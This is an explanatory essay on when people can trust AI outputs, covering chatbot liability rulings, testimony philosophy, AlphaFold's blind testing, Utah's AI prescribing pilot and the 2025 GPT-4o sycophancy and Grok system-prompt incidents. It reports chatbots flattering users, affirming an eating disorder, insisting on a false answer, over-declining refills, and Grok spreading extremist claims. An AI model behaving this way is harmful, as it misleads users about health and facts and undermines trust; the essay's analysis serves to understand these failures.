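The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot told an enquirer that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training. The clinic argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own accurate texts, that nobody could tell why it had answered as it did, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected these arguments. The clinic had easily got the chatbot reprogrammed after a consumer association complained, which the judges took as proof that it had enough control. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought its customers distrusted such answers. The court allowed a further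 appeal.

Air Canada and the clinic both used a chatbot to talk about their own business. Courts have disagreed more about companies that develop a model and offer it to the public for questions on any subject.

In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich considered several AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, that had wrongly linked two publishers to fraud. The court held that these were Google's own statements, because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages, and that Google could have checked them against those pages. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google announced an appeal and then settled. A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in September. A Berlin court had treated an overview as merely a new kind of search result, but that overview had repeated other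 websites accurately, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. A Hamburg court had earlier held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim about an association's funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

An American court took a different view in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The journalist had seen several warnings about invented answers and discovered the error within 90 minutes, according to the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). The court held that no reasonable reader in his position could have taken the answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists this as one of three grounds on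 which OpenAI won.

In all these disputes with developers, the complainant was the person or organisation the answer described. A wrong answer about Nora's painkiller damages nobody's reputation, so these rulings do little for her. Her position is closer to that of Mr Liang, a Chinese user who sued over a false answer about a university campus. When he objected, the chatbot's replies maintained that the answer was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court found no actual harm and held that the promise did not bind the company, and that users cannot reasonably treat a chatbot's output as the company's commitment. The court considered the developer's prominent warnings and use of the industry's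 standard methods for improving accuracy sufficient, but it would expect more of services specializing in health.

A suit filed in San Francisco in November 2026 may show whether an American court agrees. According to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, a Danish man alleges that ChatGPT assured him he could stop paying rent without risking eviction, and that he lost his home as a result. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

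### Giving one's word

These cases are about who must pay for a false statement. Responsibility has a different role in the assurance view of testimony, which an article in The Conversation explains with an example. A person who tells someone that it is raining takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. This is a kind of guarantee, and it gives the listener a reason to believe her. If she was only guessing and happened to be right, the listener can still feel let down, because she had no basis for the guarantee.

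A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), says that people expect someone who gives such a guarantee to stake some of her reputation on the claim and to remain available to explain what she meant and how she knows. The essay objects that nobody backs text from language models in this way.

A confident but ill-informed speaker can give their word as easily as an expert can. A guarantee seems to justify belief only if the speaker is in a position to give it, so the assurance view probably also needs something like Fricker's competence condition.

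### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply the idea of answering for one's words to machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Asserting something is an act, and a speaker answers for it as she does for her other acts.
2. Machines cannot answer for their acts.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

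The first step comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who asserts that an object is made of copper commits herself to further claims, such as that it conducts electricity, and to giving reasons if challenged. Her behaviour has to fit the claim too. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving does not really understand what he has claimed.

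For the second step, Sparrow and Flenady rely on wide agreement among writers on AI ethics. They themselves argue that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that without an expressive face and body there is no way to tell real remorse from an imitation. They accept that this explanation is controversial, but anyone who reaches the same conclusion for other reasons can still follow the rest of the argument.

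The last step allows for what they call vouching. A designer, manufacturer or regulator can take responsibility for a machine's outputs, and other people may then be justified in relying on them. The person who vouches doesn't need a full explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. But she does need reasons, because answering a challenge with only "the machine said so" offers an excuse rather than a justification.

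This would fit the argument for trusting developers well. A developer has tested its model far more than any user has, so it seems well placed to vouch for the model, though it is less clear whether developers are willing to do so.

### What developers accept

The notice under Google's summaries reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" (Boyd, *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, 2026). In the Walters case, the judge noted that ChatGPT had repeatedly warned the journalist about inaccuracies (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). The developer in Hangzhou put similar warnings on its welcome page and in its user agreement. Yet after the Munich ruling, a Google spokesperson said the company works to ensure that the "vast majority of answers provide accurate information" (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

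Google can consistently claim that most answers are accurate and warn users to check them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's overviews. At that error rate, the claim would be true and the warning would be warranted. But the claim is about answers on average, and in the notice Google tells users not to take any particular answer on its word. On the assurance view, Nora needs someone to stand behind the answer she received.

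Boyd doubts that a general warning can cancel responsibility. If a friend confidently gives you directions to a restaurant, adds that nobody is perfect, and sends you the wrong way, he still owes you an apology. The Munich court made the related point that the overview would lose much of its value if everyone had to check all the links anyway. A warning that appears under every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

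German courts decide whether a company has adopted content as its own partly by asking whether a reasonable average user would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for it. This test is quite close to the assurance view, and it implies that a company can take on responsibility by presenting answers as finished and authoritative, whatever its lawyers say later. Sparrow and Flenady would add a caution, since they distinguish a person who vouches for a machine from one held responsible against her will. A court can make Google liable for a summary, but that does not enable Google to know whether the next summary is true.

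If a chatbot's answers are the company's own statements, the company is vouching for itself when it publishes accuracy figures for the chatbot. A company that disowns the answers avoids this problem, but then it gives Nora no assurance.

### Developers and the businesses that use their models

A business that deploys a chatbot can often vouch for its answers better than the developer of the underlying model can. Air Canada knew its own refund policy, and the clinic knew its directors' qualifications. Each could have tested its chatbot on the obvious questions and corrected the answers without understanding the model's internal workings. The developer of a general chatbot faces questions on every subject, and the Hangzhou court thought that checking all the answers was not currently technically possible.

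So a customer has some reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares that she wouldn't have with a general chatbot. That reason doesn't extend to other subjects, such as mixing medicines, where the airline's knowledge of its fares is no help. According to The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), English courts have yet to decide who is responsible when an outside supplier provides the AI.

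### Thermometers and damages

A thermometer gives people good reason to believe that it is cold outside, though nobody asserts the reading, which looks like a counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion. They discuss Brandom's similar case of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together, but she cannot treat the squawk as a claim that the parrot understands and could defend. Sparrow and Flenady likewise accept that a person may watch a machine, conclude that it tracks the facts and form beliefs on that basis, but they say she is then responsible.

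This reply saves the argument, but if the listener can take responsibility herself, no developer has to. Nora could use the chatbot as an instrument if she had good evidence of its accuracy on questions like hers. She would have no one to complain to, but her belief could be as well supported as one based on a thermometer reading. However, she has very little of that evidence, and a company's willingness to accept blame would not provide it.

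Compensation for a chatbot's mistakes does not justify believing what it says. Air Canada's payment did not make its chatbot's answer true, just as fire insurance does not make a house less likely to burn. Liability affects accuracy only by giving companies a financial incentive to make fewer mistakes, which is why Schneier and Sanders favour it.

The strength of the incentive depends on how often people claim. If one misled customer in a hundred won an award the size of Moffatt's, each such false answer would cost the airline about C$8 on average, plus its own legal costs. The incentive also does not always favour accuracy. The clinic responded partly by adding a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist, which prevents false answers about specialist titles but also hinders true ones. Where a prominent warning helps to protect the developer, as it did in Hangzhou, adding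 one may be the cheapest precaution.

Nora had reasoned that a company whose chatbot regularly poisoned people would face lawsuits. That is still a reason to believe the chatbot's answer, but its strength depends on where she lives, what warning she saw and whether she could show that the chatbot caused her harm.

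## A record of success in a narrow task: AlphaFold and Utah's prescribing pilot

Nora has little evidence of how accurate her chatbot is on questions like hers. Biologists have that kind of evidence for AlphaFold2, an opaque AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Utah regulators have begun to collect it for an AI that prescribes acne treatments.

### A blind test for protein shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and from data on related proteins. It is a neural network, like the model behind a chatbot, and DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had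 measured and published.

A network trained this way might do well on published structures only because it has memorized them. Researchers can rule this out with CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers collect protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, give entrants only the amino-acid sequences, and compare the predictions with the measured structures. DeepMind therefore could not train on those structures or choose which proteins it was tested on.

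AlphaFold2 took part in the fourteenth contest, between May and July 2020. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. For each protein, they calculated the distance between the predicted and measured positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom, left out the worst-placed 5%, and took the root-mean-square average of the rest, which gives large misses extra weight. The assessors ranked the groups by adding up how much better each one's predictions were than the field's. AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 and the next best group scored 90.8. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (2021) reports that even the second-best method did better than the winner of the previous contest, and credits regular public testing with helping the whole field to improve.

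DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 as a "human" team, a category in which people may intervene, so strictly the contest tested the network together with its operators. The team later reported that an improved version did equally well without human intervention. It also tested the network on a large sample of structures released after the cutoff date for its training data, and accuracy stayed high. DeepMind ran that test itself, but the structures are public, so a sceptical biologist could repeat it.

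AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score between 0 and 100. Google DeepMind (2021) explains that the score can vary greatly along a single chain, so a biologist may learn that one stretch is probably right and that she should not rely on the next. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with measured structures and found that they reliably predicted how accurate each part was. Nora needed this kind of warning from her chatbot. Anyone who has the measured structure can check whether AlphaFold2's low scores match its errors.

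### Whether anyone has to understand the network

Biologists now rely on a system whose inner workings even specialists often cannot understand. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that philosophers cannot yet explain why this reliance is acceptable. She starts from the widely held view that modern science requires trust between people. Members of a large research team cannot check everything their colleagues do, but they are entitled to depend on them because those colleagues can answer for their work and because peer review, training and record-keeping give reasons to think they did it properly.

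Ordinary instruments fit this picture, because a scientist can trust the people who designed them and know how they work. Koskinen thinks deep neural networks do not fit it. She borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. If a network is essentially opaque to every human, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, so the scientist has nobody to trust and relies on it blindly.

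As an example of what can go wrong, Koskinen cites a small, round, psychedelic-looking picture designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, which anyone can print and put next to an object. When the picture was in view, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Testing the classifiers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness, and researchers could not fully explain it even after finding it.

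The main alternative is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. It builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. According to Koskinen, Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They can show this in four ways: by checking the program and comparing its results with reality, by testing whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, by looking at its past successes and failures, and by drawing on expert knowledge. Others can inspect these checks even though they can't see how the simulation works. Koskinen accepts that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility.

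*Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to her argument. The paper argues that scientists need compelling empirical evidence that the network is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy researchers who tested it adequately, but do not need anyone who understands everything the network learned in training.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen sets the standard for responsibility too high. He thinks developers can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding how it works internally, if they design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI. Researchers don't fully understand their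 own minds, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalizations. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for human science. Peters also worries that Koskinen's argument gives AI companies an excuse to avoid responsibility.

Peters's example of the child does not fully support his argument. A parent's payment for a broken window is no reason to believe what the child says, just as Air Canada's payment did not make its chatbot accurate. His comparison with researchers is stronger, since science clearly works without anyone understanding scientists' brains. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong. Referees know to look for a small sample or a convenient omission, whereas hardly anyone would have thought to look for the toaster patch. Koskinen is therefore right that tests leave a gap when nobody understands the system,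 because testers can only try what they think of.

Koskinen is less convincing when she concludes that scientists have nobody to trust. A biologist who uses AlphaFold2 can trust the CASP organisers to have kept the answers secret and the laboratories to have measured the proteins properly. These people can answer for their work and understand all of it, since none of it requires knowing how the network functions. *Of opaque oracles* therefore keeps more of Koskinen's view than its conclusion suggests. Both positions require accountable people, but they differ on what those people must know.

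The biologist hardly needs to trust DeepMind, because a dishonest or careless developer would have done badly in the CASP contest. If every AI model faced a test like this, users could mostly stop asking whether its developer was honest.

Biologists have more reason to trust AlphaFold than its past successes alone. They know that new proteins obey the same physics as the tested ones and often share ancestors with them, and the contest included proteins unlike any with a known shape. This helps answer the philosopher Duede's objection that no simple extrapolation from past successes, general or specific, justifies belief in the reliability of a deep-learning model. Fricker had a similar concern when she mentioned the chicken that trusts the farmer, but the chicken had no comparable reason to expect that next week would be like this one.

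### An AI that prescribes acne cream

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app costs $4.99 a month. A patient photographs her face and fills in her medical history. The AI scores the acne's severity and picks a treatment from a fixed list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list contains eight creams and gels. The pilot is open only to adults with mild or moderate acne. It excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

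Physicians check the AI's work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it goes out. From then until about the 500th patient, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that they check only a sample, weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and monthly according to HealthDay. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed agreement, gives the minimum sample as 10% of cases. The AI can move to the next stage only if its prescriptions agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should go to a physician at once.

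So the first hundred patients don't have to rely on the AI. They can believe that the cream suits them because a physician has looked at their case and agreed. The 101st patient has to rely on the record of those cases.

The state, the physicians and the company all contribute to that record. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company may propose safety benchmarks but cannot set them, that the office verifies the key figures itself, and that a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. Companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. These requirements offer patients a good deal more than a notice that AI can make mistakes. But the office also says that a pilot is not an endorsement, and a patient would be wrong to treat it as one, because Utah approved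 the pilot to find out how well the AI works.

Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested over 10,000 cases in advance. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company that wants the approval. The pilot includes some outside checking. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, remains opposed and doubts that an AI practising medicine alone could meet the standards for human doctors.

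### What a run without errors establishes

Suppose physicians review the first 100 cases and find no errors. The AI's true error rate might still be above zero, since even an unreliable system can have a lucky run. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

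*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 cases this is about 3%, and for 500 cases about 0.6%. If the AI's error rate were higher than that, it would get through that many cases without an error less than one time in twenty.

The agreement doesn't demand a clean run, though. With a bar of 95%, the AI can advance after physicians have disagreed with five of its first 100 prescriptions. The same method, extended to allow for some disagreements, gives these bounds:

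| Cases reviewed | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 10.2% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 6.9% |

An AI could therefore pass the first stage even if physicians would overrule it in a tenth of cases. But a disagreement does not always mean the AI was wrong. In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When they wanted more information first, a second physician usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the results suggest that an agreement rate partly measures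 how often doctors disagree with each other.

Reviewers can also miss errors. A physician who sees the AI's proposal before forming her own opinion may be inclined to approve it without close scrutiny. If reviewers catch only half the errors, finding none in 100 cases gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 6%, and finding none in 500 gives about 1.2%. CASP is stronger in this respect because its assessors compare each prediction with a laboratory measurement instead of a second opinion.

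The calculation also assumes that the next patient is like the earlier ones. If only five of the first 100 patients had very dark skin, a clean record on those five would leave an upper bound of 45% for the next such patient. Utah seems to have noticed a version of this problem. The Doctronic pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group with few prescriptions could have advanced almost untested. Under the new one, a clean record on 250 prescriptions gives a bound of about 1.2% for that group.

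Whether a bound on the error rate is good enough depends on how much harm an error would do. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that the most likely side effects of its treatments are redness, dryness and peeling. An error rate of 0.6% seems tolerable for those. For an error that could kill someone, a regulator might want a bound of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. Checking only a sample makes rare errors even harder to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and physicians check 10% of the 1,000, they will probably miss it. The Utah office is sensibly less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo, and it has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far.

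### Why the record does not transfer to a chatbot

Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. AlphaFold2 earned its reputation as an instrument by answering one kind of question very well. People consult a general chatbot more as they would an expert, and on far more subjects than any expert would attempt. For several reasons, the success of narrow systems is weak evidence that a chatbot's answers are reliable.

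Most importantly, a chatbot's users can ask anything in any words, and an answer may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. Nolla's AI only chooses from eight treatments for one condition, and a physician can say whether the choice was right. As with Nora's medicines, a user can infer little about one topic from good results on another. To bound the error rate at 0.6% on each of 1,000 topics, experts would have to check 500,000 answers without finding an error. A large company could perhaps afford that, but no list of topics would cover everything people ask.

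The model also changes. Jumper and colleagues stress that AlphaFold2 was a completely different model from the AlphaFold that entered the previous contest, so the earlier results were not evidence about it, despite the shared name. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months has to start a new record each time. Even a modest adjustment can matter. Physicians thought Doctronic's AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and one of the company's founders said it could tune the system to approve more. That might be an improvement, but the earlier agreement rate would not show how safe the extra approvals were.

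Finally, most topics have no equivalent of CASP. The contest works because laboratories keep producing answers that nobody has published yet. The correct answers on drug interactions or tax rules are already on the web, so a chatbot may have learned them in training, along with the test questions. Examiners can write new questions and keep them secret, but somebody independent has to do this for each subject and repeat it as models change.

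A chatbot could still have a good record on a narrow part of what it does, and Nora's question is a promising candidate. Utah's longest list of medicines for refills has about 200 entries, which form about 19,900 pairs. Pharmacists could draw 500 of those pairs at random, ask the chatbot about each and check the answers against reference works. If they found no mistakes, Nora would have good evidence about pairs from that list, as long as the company had not since changed the model. If she also had a kidney condition, she would need a test that included patients like her.

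## Alignment procedures that failed: ChatGPT and Grok in 2025

A test of Nora's chatbot on 500 pairs of medicines is good evidence only until the company changes the model. In April 2025, OpenAI made an unannounced change to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. In May and again in July, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started spreading far-right claims after changes to its instructions. Trust in a developer includes trust in its alignment procedures and other methods for making a model behave as intended. Those procedures and methods failed publicly in these cases, and the companies explained why.

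### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of what happened to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press under an answer.

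OpenAI released the new version over 24 and 25 April. It was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of giving them good answers. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

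By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How approval can outweigh truth

Nobody at OpenAI needed to want a flatterer for the training to produce one. After a model has learned to imitate good answers, OpenAI improves it by reinforcement learning, which goes roughly like this:

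1. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers.
2. OpenAI scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
3. OpenAI adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over a great many prompts.

Suppose that Nora's two medicines are in fact dangerous together, and she tells the chatbot she is sure they are safe. One possible answer corrects her and another agrees with her. Let the judges of quality give the correction 0.7 and the agreeable answer 0.5, since the agreeable one is well written and they only half notice the mistake. Let 50% of users in her position approve of the correction and 80% approve of being told they are right. If approval counts for a share *w* of the total score, the two answers get:

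- correction: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*
- agreement: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*

Agreement wins once *w* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the judges prefer the true answer by *q* and users prefer the agreeable one by *a*, agreement wins when *w* is greater than *q*/(*q* + *a*). With *a* fixed at 0.3, the threshold depends heavily on how well the judges can recognize the truth:

| Judges' preference for the true answer | Agreement wins when approval's share exceeds |
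|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest change could do a lot of damage. A share of 20% would be harmless on questions where mistakes are obvious, but would reward agreement where the judges can barely tell right from wrong. Users often can't check the answers to those questions either. A user who asks because she doesn't know the answer can say whether she liked the reply, but usually not whether it was true.

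OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In a shorter account published earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### Why the tests did not stop it

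Before its release, the update mostly did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI had published guidelines instructing the model to avoid it.

OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include how often people press thumbs-up, and it had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in this trial whether or not its answers were any good. The protein contest AlphaFold2 entered did not have this problem, because it compared predictions with experimentally determined structures.

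The only check that detected the problem was the least formal one, in which experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI chose to rely on the encouraging numbers instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake. They might have, but some of OpenAI's own experts partly noticed it and the release went ahead anyway. To make a difference, outsiders would have needed the power to delay the release or a way to warn the public.

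OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes try models on volunteers before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Grok's altered instructions

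A developer can also steer a model without retraining it by rewriting its system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. This can change the answers everyone gets.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. A day later Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust.

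xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever did it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok day and night. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok's instructions protected Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed that change on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

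The July failure began with a deliberate change to Grok's instructions. When Grok correctly stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a weekend update told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", praising Adolf Hitler and repeating stereotypes about Jews. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day.

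In a later apology, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed a different set of instructions. It said it had run experiments to find the ones responsible and had identified three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions together led Grok to go along with extremist users. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please", CBS News reported. So the July failure was partly sycophancy too, though it came from a few written instructions, whereas OpenAI's came from a reward signal.

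### Competence and sincerity

Applying Fricker's division of trustworthiness into competence and sincerity to the companies helps to separate the ChatGPT and Grok cases. OpenAI's failure was mainly one of competence. By releasing the update, it implied that the new version was better. By its own account, it believed this and was wrong because its tests could not detect the fault.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to take trial users' positive reactions at face value, because people probably use a chatbot more if they enjoy it. Even a sincere company can find it easiest to believe the results that suit it.

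The May incident at xAI comes closer to a failure of sincerity, because someone was able to choose what Grok would say about a political subject. But the person who wrote the instruction may have believed it, and so been sincere in Fricker's sense. Readers were misled about the source of the answer. They would naturally have taken it for the model's summary of what is known, when someone had dictated the conclusion in advance. If Nora's chatbot had secret instructions to recommend one manufacturer's painkiller, she would want to know about them even if the people who wrote them sincerely thought it was the best on the market.

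The public evidence doesn't show whether the instruction came from the top of the company or from a rogue employee. The first would be worse, but in either case xAI's procedures failed to stop it. To trust an organisation, we need to trust that it can stop its own members from misusing their position, and honest management is not enough if anyone with access can change the model's answers. The July instructions about the media were official policy, so controls on rogue employees would not have caught them. The praise of Hitler was presumably not policy, so that part was a failure of competence.

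Someone who secretly alters a chatbot's answers on a subject has to care about that subject, so Grok's behaviour in May was a strong reason to distrust it on South African politics and a weaker reason to distrust it on headaches. Sycophancy can affect any subject on which the user reveals her opinion, so OpenAI's failure, though more innocent, was probably more dangerous for someone in Nora's position.

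### What a user could have known

ChatGPT users had very little warning. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A user who looked up the company's guidelines would have been reassured to find that they discouraged sycophancy.

Some users noticed the flattery themselves, but it is much harder to notice when a chatbot agrees with something you already believe than when it calls a silly idea brilliant. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that 80% of the pairs of medicines people ask about are safe, and that a chatbot answers a neutral question correctly 90% of the time. If it says a pair is safe, the chance that the pair is dangerous is under 3%. Suppose instead that the user asks, "These are fine together, aren't they?", and that the chatbot says yes to 95% of the safe pairs but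 also to 40% of the dangerous ones. The chance of danger after a yes is then about 9.5%, more than three times as high, though the answer may be word for word the same. A user who knows about the problem can protect herself to some extent by asking neutrally, or by asking again as if she believed the opposite.

Grok's users could not read its instructions in May 2025, because xAI started publishing them only afterwards. They noticed the interference because Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If Grok had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, the interference might have gone on for a long time.

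By July anyone could read xAI's published instructions for Grok, and PolitiFact notes that they changed over the holiday weekend, before the antisemitic posts. A careful reader could have predicted more provocative political answers, though hardly "MechaHitler". The published record was also incomplete, because Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend, one of the three that xAI blamed, never appeared in the history of its published prompts. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand.

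Even a complete copy of the system prompt would not have shown how else xAI shaped Grok's answers. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the system prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted it in some other way. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods as well.

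### What an admission is worth

OpenAI published its detailed account of the failure a week after the release, and xAI responded to each of its own failures within days. Whether these responses should make people trust the companies more depends on what the companies admitted.

News of a failure should lower a user's opinion of the procedures that allowed it, whether she hears it from the company or from a newspaper. The company's admission is separate evidence about its honesty. This evidence is weak if millions of people have already seen the failure, because a dishonest company would admit it too. Volunteering something embarrassing that outsiders could not have found out is stronger evidence, as when OpenAI revealed that it had no release test for sycophancy and had overruled its own testers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called OpenAI's first account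 "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

xAI's July explanation was also specific, and naming the exact sentences at fault is more than many companies would do. But one of those sentences was missing from the record that xAI had created to reassure people. Its explanations in February and May put the blame on individuals and gave outsiders no way to check. A user can reasonably give OpenAI more credit for candour than xAI.

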